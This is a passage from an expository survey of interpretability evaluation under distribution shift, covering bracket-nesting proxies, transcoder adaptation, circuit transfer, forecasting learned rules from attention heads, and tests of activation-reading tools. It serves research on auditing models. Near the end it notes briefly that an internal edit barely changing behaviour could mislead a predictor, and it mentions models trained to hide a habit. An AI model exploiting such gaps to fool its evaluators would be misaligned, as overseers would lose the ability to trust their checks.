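*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, ICML 2024) is the most direct study of proxies on shifted data. Its models were small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained to predict the next symbol in 200,000 strings of properly nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep.

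To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one still open. It appears to do this using depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. After "([]" the depth is 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 was the round one, so if the next character is a closing bracket, it must be round. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second uses it to attend to the bracket that needs closing.

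Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, where each position has a query and a key of 32 numbers, in three ways.

- **Singular vectors.** Find the few directions that account for most of the queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, and discard the rest.
- **Clustering.** Sort the queries and keys from those strings into groups, and replace each one with the centre of its group.
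- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. This uses no data.

They then compared each proxy with the original on four test sets of 20,000 strings. The first used the same patterns of opening and closing as the training data but with different bracket types. Two had new patterns, one in strings of up to 32 symbols and the other in longer strings. The fourth had deeper nesting. The original model's accuracy, measured on closing brackets at least 10 positions from the brackets they close, was nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75 per cent on deeper nesting.

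The singular-vector proxy kept only four of the 32 dimensions, yet it made almost the same predictions as the model on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably from the model's, although the model still did well. The clustering proxy had the same weakness. The one-hot attention proxy was faithful on every test set except the one with greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the model. The proxies fitted to data therefore made the model's generalisation look worse than it was, and the one that used no data made it look better.

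A cruder mechanism can do better than the model. Suppose that on a deeply nested string the model gives 40 per cent of its attention to the correct bracket, which is round, and 30 per cent to each of two square ones. The square brackets together outweigh the round one, so the model may answer wrongly. One-hot attention uses only the round bracket and avoids this error. This fits the results, since much of the proxy's advantage came from strings on which the model attended most to the correct position but still answered wrongly.

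An appendix to the study reports nearly identical results on the long strings with new patterns and on a fresh sample from the training source. Such a sample consists almost entirely of patterns the model has never seen, because forty brackets of one type can nest in about 6.6 billion patterns. The long strings are therefore not out-of-distribution inputs in the sense used here. The set with familiar patterns, whose longest string had 30 symbols, was the unusual one. It is reassuring that an ordinary held-out sample would have exposed the failure, but this means that only the strings with deeper nesting provide evidence in this experiment about inputs that the source doesn't produce.

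On that set, a proxy with eight dimensions made errors similar to the model's at shallow depths, but the two diverged beyond depth 10. The proxy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the model often handled. Both tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. Matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, so the model's activations encode whether a depth is odd or even. The proxy kept this coarse feature but lost the finer ones that separate depth 9 from depth 11.

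### Computer code, and why the gaps arise

The same researchers repeated the singular-vector test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained four-layer models with four heads per layer on Java functions whose brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one head at a time. The proxies matched the model more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not visibly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code also indicates which bracket comes next.

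The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as low as 61 per cent on the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which needs precise information about earlier text to copy from the right place. These figures include only characters that the model predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the proxies made the same mistakes as the model.

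Friedman and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that a proxy fitted to a sample of data keeps what varies in that sample, so adding the new kinds of input to the sample might close some gaps. This can't explain why one-hot attention failed, because it used no sample. The other is that a feature can matter a great deal for unusual inputs but account for little of the variation in activations. A method that keeps the largest directions will discard a feature that contributes 1 per cent of the variation, which causes errors only on inputs that the model can't handle without that feature.

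They compare this with research on the retina, which long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Experiments with these stimuli could not have revealed that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

The models were small, and each experiment simplified only one component. The researchers point out that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but they did not test this.

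### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For large language models, researchers now often start from a learned dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that reads an activation, describes it with a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation from the list. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out. Both have the form

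*ĥ* = *Wz* + *b*,

where *z* is the list of strengths, each column of *W* is the direction that one feature adds, *b* is a constant and *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. If each feature has a readable meaning, such as "names of countries", the list works as an explanation. But people train dictionaries on one collection of text and then use them on others.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a dictionary's strongest directions are from those of the model's activations on new text. For any kind of text, some directions account for most of the size of the activations, and the strongest *r* of them span what the researchers call the active subspace. The faithfulness gap, Δ, is the distance between the active subspace on the new text and the subspace spanned by the dictionary's own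 strongest *r* directions. With *r* = 64, as in their measurements on language models, Δ ranges from 0 when the two subspaces coincide to 11.3 when they are orthogonal.

They prove two propositions about it.

- The active subspace can move only so far when the text changes. The limit is proportional to the change in the second-moment matrix, which records how strong the activations are in each direction and how they vary together. It is looser when the directions just inside and just outside the subspace are almost equally strong.
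- Projecting new activations onto the dictionary's subspace loses more than projecting them onto the best subspace of the same size. The extra loss lies between two multiples of Δ².

In two dimensions with *r* = 1, the two multiples are equal. Suppose activations on the new text have an average squared size of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary aligned with the stronger direction has a loss of 1. If the dictionary's direction is instead off by 30 degrees, then Δ² = 2 sin²30° = 0.5, and the extra loss is (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2, for a total of 3.

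Both results concern how well a subspace captures activations. To test faithfulness to the model's behaviour, Lim and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured the change in the model's loss. The table gives their results for transcoders on web text newer than the model's training data, on company financial filings, and on prompts designed to induce false statements. On ordinary text, the gap was 5.89 for GPT-2 small and 7.73 for Pythia-1.4B.

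| Model | New text | Gap Δ | Change in loss, frozen transcoder | Change in loss, adapted transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Newer web text | 6.17 | 0.0281 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2 small | Financial filings | 9.79 | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small | Misleading prompts | 9.97 | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Newer web text | 8.72 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Financial filings | 10.75 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
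| Pythia-1.4B | Misleading prompts | 10.46 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

The size of the gap predicts the change in loss poorly. For the frozen GPT-2 transcoder, the gap is much larger on financial filings than on newer web text, but the change in loss is smaller. The changes in loss are also modest, since even a change of 0.0473 corresponds to only about a 5 per cent change in the probability of the right next token. Because the comparison covers only shifted text, it shows that the frozen transcoders could be improved on that text, but not how much of their shortfall the shift caused.

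The geometric account is even weaker for sparse autoencoders. The gap between their dictionaries and the active subspace was already 9.76 and 9.95 on ordinary text, close to the maximum, so it had little room to grow. It rose only to about 11 on the filings and the misleading prompts.

The adapted transcoders use Lim and colleagues' remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer. It rotates the dictionary's directions onto the active subspace of the new text, then adjusts them to reconstruct the new activations better, leaving the feature strengths unchanged. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes under three seconds for either model. It usually matched or beat retraining the dictionary on 100 million tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it reduced the change in loss on the misleading prompts only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

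One of their experiments shows that closing the gap isn't enough. They scored explanations by how much removing the 32 most important features lowers the model's answer, since a faithful explanation should name features that matter. For the GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 (measured with fewer directions) to 0, but it also reduced the score from 0.74 to 0.44. With both steps, the score was 0.96, although the gap was 1.59.

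Adapting a dictionary also changes the interpretation. The same features are active, but each now adds a different direction, and the researchers note that a feature's meaning and effects may change as a result. On a prompt where the model predicts "American", three features on balance favoured other words over nationalities before the adaptation, but favoured nationalities after it. Adapting the dictionary is useful to someone who already has a sample of the new text. It is not evidence for the original interpretation, which failed its test, and the adapted interpretation still needs to be tested on new inputs.

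### Published circuits on altered prompts

A short algorithm describes the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail because it would drop both names. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, an added remark says that Mary was happy, and the model must then name the person to whom John gives a drink. Both names occur twice in this prompt, and in another variant Mary occurs three times.

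| Prompts | Model: right name's probability relative to the wrong one's | Circuit: the same ratio | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 23 | 0.895 |
| Recipient named twice | 8 | 15 | 1.285 |
| Recipient named three times | 3.4 | 24 | 2.586 |

The score is the circuit's average preference for the right name, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the model's, so 1 would be ideal. The circuit answers almost perfectly on all three kinds of prompt, so it misrepresents the model on the new kinds, where the model has increasing difficulty.

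Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit contains heads that detect repeated names, and the ablation used to test it cuts off their input from every word except the second "John". This does no harm on the original prompts, because John is the only repeated name. On the new prompts, some heads in the full model divide their attention between John and Mary, but in the circuit they can respond only to John, so the ablation in effect determines which name the circuit rules out.

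They then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. These circuits scored 0.77 and 0.78. The researchers call this surprisingly good generalisation, which is fair for the list of components. The published algorithm did not generalise, because it cannot produce an answer when both names repeat, and the model usually still does. Part of what the model does instead depends on word order, and the model performs better when the recipient's name comes first. Even for the original prompts, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders.

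Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They searched for a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each circuit on the related variants, and counted a failure when the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

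| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplies three quarters of the pairs. In this task, the model is given a list of items and boxes and asked a question such as what box D contains. In one of the larger models, the circuit for questions about the first item on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Agreement between circuits declined steadily as the distance between their list positions increased. The repeated-sequence circuits, however, carried over to new prompts every time.

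Putting all the variants into the data from the start makes a circuit cover more inputs, but a high score on that data is not evidence that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues tried mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and boxes, in the 8-billion-parameter model. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit discovered on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it looks like two mechanisms joined together.

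### Choosing the shifts

A new test set is most informative when the tester can say in advance which explanations it should distinguish. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends shifts in the input that preserve the claimed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. For the indirect-object algorithm, the plan might look like this.

| Change to the prompt | What it separates | Does the algorithm still give an answer? |
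|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two names | Dropping the repeated name from dropping the name in a fixed position | Yes |
| Use names, places and objects absent from the evaluation set | A general rule from one tied to particular words | Yes |
| Name the recipient twice | Dropping the repeated name from dropping the giver | No |

If the algorithm still gives an answer, a mismatch with the model counts against the interpretation. If it gives none, as in the last row, a mismatch shows where the interpretation stops applying, but not that it was wrong about the original prompts. Writing down which case applies before running the test prevents an argument about it afterwards.

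Each set of test inputs should break one correlation and leave the others intact. Friedman and colleagues divided their new patterns by length for this reason. The strings with familiar patterns were all short, so if the strings with new patterns had all been long, it would have been impossible to tell whether the proxy failed because of the pattern or the length. Tests that combine several changes become useful once the interpretation has passed a test of each change separately.

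The results also need a trivial baseline. On the reserved strings of the parentheses task, some models answer True almost every time, so a program that ignored the string would match them almost perfectly. If *A* is the proxy's rate of agreement with the model and *B* is the baseline's, then

(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

is the share of the remaining disagreement that the proxy removes. A proxy with 96 per cent agreement sounds excellent, but against a constant answer that reaches 95 per cent it removes only a fifth. Suitable baselines include the model's most common answer, a random circuit of the same size and the simplest shortcut that fits the original data. Zhang and colleagues used a control of this sort when they tried to make circuits reproduce more errors by replacing the ablated activations with values taken from prompts the model gets wrong. This helped, but simply adding a constant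 in favour of the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors.

### No list of shifts covers every input

A model in use will meet inputs that nobody put on the test list, and an interpretation can fail on them. For example, one-hot attention matched the model on familiar patterns and on both short and long new ones, so a tester who stopped there would have had no warning of problems at greater depth. Testing on these sets would also be unlikely to reveal a hidden branch that responds to one rare input.

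If a proxy and a model agree on all of 20,000 strings drawn at random from one source, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.015 per cent of strings from that source. This limit doesn't apply to strings from any other source, however many more the tester draws from the first.

A failure is more conclusive than a pass, because if the proxy and the model disagree on even one set of inputs, the interpretation doesn't hold there. A pass still removes from *C*(*I*, *D*) the rivals that would have behaved differently on the new inputs, so it is most useful when the tester chose the shift with a plausible rival in mind. The steady decline on the box task also suggests that results sometimes extend to nearby inputs. A circuit that does well on questions about the first and third items will probably also do well on questions about the second, though that is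 an extrapolation from one task.

Biderman and colleagues argue that such tests should be a normal part of evaluating an interpretation, and their argument doesn't depend on having a complete list. They treat an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis, which should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. They cite earlier work in which neurons and directions in the language model BERT seemed to encode simple concepts, partly because the researchers had looked at narrow datasets. They also ask for random baselines, citing evidence that common measures of an explanation's faithfulness can mislead on text from a new domain. The paper contains no new experiment on this point, and its main thesis is that researchers should study how training produces mechanisms. But following the advice takes little extra work, since anyone who has built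 a proxy can run it on a few thousand more inputs.

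## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internal structure

A proxy model produces an output for every new input, so a tester can compare it with the original model without deciding what the original has learned. In a stricter test, the tester has to decide what a model has learned by studying its internals only on familiar inputs, then predict its outputs on unfamiliar ones and check the predictions.

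The tester must record the forecast before seeing the outputs, as with a frozen proxy. There are many ways to describe what each attention head attends to, so someone who already knows the model's answers can keep trying descriptions until one fits.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes two interpretations of a machine translation system that researchers can tell apart only by their predictions for unseen inputs. The system may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it may use gender directly. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the experiments, but they predict different behaviour out of distribution, and someone who wants to correct the system needs to know which is right.

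### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Li and colleagues built their 270 parentheses classifiers to make this kind of forecast possible. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks parameters. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data.

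The reserved strings have equal counts but bad nesting, so a model's score is the percentage of them it labels False. A model that follows Equal-Count perfectly scores 0, and one that follows Nested perfectly scores 100. Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0, and 61 of those had one layer. Only 28 scored 90 per cent or more, including three that scored 100. Many three-layer models fall between the two rules, although the researchers describe rule-following as categorical because the models form clusters. Saying that a model follows Nested therefore usually describes a tendency.

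A third cluster of eighteen models output True for reserved strings that begin with an opening parenthesis and False for the rest, and scored about 55 per cent. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where every model was at least 99 per cent accurate. The rule would have been right only about three quarters of the time there, because every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do half of the False examples.

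All 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay. The other 12 models of that kind learned Equal-Count, as did every one-layer model trained with weight decay. The researchers suspect that the cause is a leftover circuit that helped early in training and that the models later learned to suppress only on familiar strings. Weight decay tends to remove such circuits. Many one-layer models that ended with Equal-Count had the same score of about 55 per cent earlier in training, but this supports the explanation only indirectly, since the researchers did not isolate the circuit.

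Ordinary training appears to have given these 18 models a mechanism similar to the hypothetical hidden branch for −7 in the first section.

### Attention heads that forecast the nesting rule

Li and colleagues call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point, which Nested forbids. In "())(", only the third position is a violation, because by then there are two closing parentheses and one opening one.

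The models give their answer at a marker after the last symbol, so the researchers measured how much attention each head gives from that marker to each position. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. In the example, attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 would qualify, since the violation gets 0.6 and no other position gets more than 0.2. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

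Hierarchical heads were mainly of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Of the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type.

The prediction was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would answer False to most of the reserved strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head did so. Only 68 per cent of the models that behaved this way had such a head, so its absence is much weaker evidence of a model's behaviour than its presence. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned Nested.

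Those percentages come from the population in which the researchers had studied the heads. They also tested three predictors on held-out models and scored each by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor uses | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out combinations of depth and weight decay |
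|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models have already been tested, how a model was trained predicts its behaviour on unseen inputs better than its internals do. Internals become useful when the combination of settings is new, although only six combinations contained both kinds of model and could be scored. The five statistics, which do not involve nesting (one is the largest attention weight), predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The internals therefore contain information that helps predict behaviour, but this comparison does not show that understanding the heads improves the predictions.

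### Models that turn statements into questions

The second population consisted of 79 six-layer language models trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It can succeed by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule).

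The linear rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while the hierarchical rule turns it into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Training contained no sentences of this kind. All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, and they differed essentially only in their random starting parameters and data order, so no one could have predicted from the training settings which rule each one learned.

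Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that give more than 0.2 of their attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent (about 45) mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and these made up 85 per cent of all the models that did. About 8 of the 20 models without such a head must therefore have followed the rule too. The difference is real but much less decisive than the result for parentheses.

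The researchers call these heads "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", but that name is an interpretation, and the heads may instead detect the first auxiliary. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that detects the first one would meet the same definition.

### Predictive value and causal faithfulness

An interpretation has predictive value if it helps people forecast what a model will do. It is causally faithful if changing the parts of the model it identifies changes the output in the way it implies. Li and colleagues found that an interpretation can have one of these properties without the other, although people often assume that the two go together.

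A causal test forced every head in the parentheses models to attend equally to all earlier symbols. This ablation removes the heads' attention patterns, but a transformer can in principle still check nesting under the constraint. The score on the reserved strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads support Nested, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads therefore seem to work against the rule, even though their presence indicates that a model follows it. Ablating one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same directions.

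This result comes from classifying heads by what they did on the reserved strings. When the researchers classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, ablation tended to lower the score for both types. One reason may be that heads change roles. Every reserved string ends on a position that is not a violation, so a sign-matching head should attend to the non-violations. But 25 per cent of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations instead. The evidence for suppression is therefore strongest for heads that keep their sign-matching behaviour on the reserved strings.

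In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads neither support nor suppress the rule, at least under these interventions, but their presence still helps predict whether a model follows it.

A feature can predict a rule without causing it, because training can produce both. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies link red hair with tolerance to painkillers, but nobody would expect dyeing someone's hair to change their tolerance. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the Nested rule, or may support it on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

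Their ablations also cast doubt on causal tests that use only familiar data. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of just 0.6 per cent, but had large effects on the reserved ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. The researchers think that backup circuits may compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable elsewhere. If so, a component that looks dispensable on the evaluation set may be essential on other inputs.

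### Checking whether the usual mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that causal features predict best. They studied mainly one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether it would answer a given input correctly. They used five tasks, each with two kinds of distribution shift.

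- In indirect-object sentences, they wrote the names in Chinese or turned the prompt into a story with a question.
- When asking whether a price lay between two bounds, they changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- When asking for a city's country, they changed the language of the template or used example cities from a single country.
- In multiple-choice exam questions, they relabelled the options or added a fifth one claiming that the answer was A.
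- After telling the model to pretend it did not know the Harry Potter books, they asked it to identify longer passages or reworded the request.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with distributed alignment search, which finds where the model stores an important variable on familiar inputs that it answers correctly. Suppose the variable is the country, and a prompt in a new template asks about Lyon. The model answers "France". The tester copies the country part of the activation from this run into a run on a familiar prompt about Osaka. If that run now also answers "France", the new prompt produced a normal value of the variable. After repeating this with *k* familiar prompts, the tester calculates

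score = (number of runs that give the new prompt's answer) / *k*.

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer without using the usual mechanism, and so is more likely to be wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But the method can miss errors that come through the usual mechanism, such as a false fact that the model retrieves.

Value probing, a method that needs less computation, trains a simple classifier to read the variable and uses the classifier's certainty as the score. Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence in its output and with probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC values for one shift from each task. For confidence, it gives the best result from four versions.

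| Shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at the last word of the prompt | Probe at the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | >0.99 |
| Countries: template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
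| Exam questions: misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Results on familiar inputs would not have revealed this advantage. On familiar inputs in the price task, the probe at the last word of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.96 and counterfactual simulation had 0.91, but the probe fell to 0.63 with a new currency symbol.

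The researchers also varied the strength of one shift by changing which country the example cities came from. The model was right about 89 per cent of the time when they all came from Vietnam, and 72 per cent when they all came from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 between these two cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 for all seven countries tested.

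Knowing the causal variable's location explains only part of this success. Value probing uses the same location but reached only 0.61 with Chinese names, worse than the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest choosing, among locations with similar causal effects, the one that best predicts correctness.

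### Why the two findings are compatible

Huang and colleagues try to identify which of one model's answers are wrong. For this, it makes sense to monitor a variable that the answers depend on, because a fault in it is likely to produce a wrong answer. Li and colleagues try to identify which rule a model has learned, and compare the model with others. For that purpose, any trace that usually accompanies the rule is useful, whether or not the rule depends on it.

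The parentheses forecast and counterfactual simulation also use different evidence. The forecast relies entirely on familiar strings. Counterfactual simulation locates the variable on familiar inputs but reads its value on each new input after the model has processed it, so it is more a check on individual answers than a forecast. It also has some protection against changes in a component's role, because each score tests whether the variable still works on the new input.

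The kind of shift also matters. Huang and colleagues chose changes that made the task harder without changing how the model ought to solve it, so the main question was whether the familiar mechanism still worked. On the reserved parentheses strings, the familiar mechanism may work perfectly and still be the wrong one. For example, an Equal-Count model that correctly counts the symbols in ")(" will answer True, and a check that its counting is intact would support that answer.

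Someone could settle the matter by applying both approaches to the same population. They would use swaps on familiar strings to look in each parentheses model for a variable that records whether a violation has occurred, then test whether finding one predicts the Nested rule better than the attention heads do. If it did, the heads would look like a convenient substitute for a causal analysis that nobody had yet done well. If the heads still predicted it better, causal tests on familiar data would be missing something that matters for generalisation.

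### Whether tools help more than reading the transcript

Neither study shows that a model's internals help predict the varied behaviour seen in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using CHIVE, an automated system developed through an Anthropic fellowship programme. CHIVE collects a model's responses to many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompts to find the cause, and has a separate judge review the evidence.

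In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function called randomNum(max, min). Its answer for randomNum(10, 2) was 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. AI agents then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also call a tool up to five times to read the model's activations on that transcript. The table gives the agents'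 AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Agent | Transcript only | With an activation oracle | With a natural-language autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools clearly made Gemini's worse. More tool calls, other prompts and a second target model didn't change the result.

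The tools did influence the agents. In one transcript, Gemma called a tool with the streaming channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, such as xqc, and the agent using them concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it eliminated the behaviour, as the agent reading only the transcript had predicted.

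Such descriptions usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connect them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001. The autoencoder also made the agent more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74 to 81 per cent but lowered it on true ones from 73 to 63 per cent.

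The agents could only read activations, so CHIVE gives no evidence against methods that change them. Changing activations, as counterfactual simulation does, would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. CHIVE also covers only behaviour that a simple prompt edit can explain, and the highest accuracy a predictor could reach is unknown.

In their blog post on the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models. In these reports, Anthropic uses similar tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model thought its conduct was legitimate. The researchers still consider the tools potentially valuable there, but would treat causal claims based on them only as suggestive. They also note that most of these case studies don't show what someone could have concluded from the transcript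 alone. That comparison takes little effort, and without it a reader can't tell how much the tool contributed.

The same tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a particular habit. The researchers think such training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an unusual reading stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. *Pando* (2026) also uses specially trained models, which follow a known decision rule, and tests whether tools help an agent predict their answers to new inputs. Such tests have an exact right answer, but tools that succeed in them may not work on behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

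### Models unlike the ones studied

A predictor that works across a population of models reflects which properties usually occur together in models of that kind. For example, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted the circuit that an image model uses for each class of object in different styles of picture. They scored each model by taking the average similarity between circuits for the same class in two styles and subtracting the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations.

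They also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that a model with higher accuracy on new styles always has a higher underlying score. They checked this assumption on their own models but did not derive it. Even on those models the correlation was 0.88, so some pairs of models were in the wrong order, though sampling error may explain part of this.

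*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that overlap between the components a model uses for different formats predicts whether its arithmetic carries over from one format to another. The researchers cannot explain why, or say when the relationship should fail to hold. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its output predicted correctness at least as well.

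For the parentheses models, training settings went from the best predictor to almost useless when the combination of settings was new, and predictions based on hierarchical heads also lost much of their advantage over chance. The new models had the same task, data and basic design as the old ones. Li and colleagues warn that their approach will be harder to apply to larger models, where individual heads matter less and nobody knows the candidate rules in advance. A tester with one large model also can't train hundreds of similar ones to learn which traces are informative.

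A predictor that lacks causal faithfulness can also be fooled by internal changes that barely affect a model's behaviour. For example, flattening the attention of a question-forming model's Main Auxiliary-Detecting head hardly changes what the model does on average. But if the model has no other such head, the predictor now classifies it as having none and makes the opposite forecast. Someone could make such a change to mislead a tester, and an unusual training method could produce one by accident.

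## Guarantees over a range of inputs, and warnings where there are none

Forecasts based on a model's internals are right for most models of a familiar kind. Someone who relies on one particular model may want a firmer guarantee, such as a limit on how often it fails. The simplest limit comes from random sampling and requires no interpretation of the model.

### What a million samples can guarantee

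Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently from a distribution *P* and finds no failures. A failure might be a wrong answer, or a disagreement between the model and a proxy. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

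3/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000,000, the limit is 0.000003, or three failures per million inputs.

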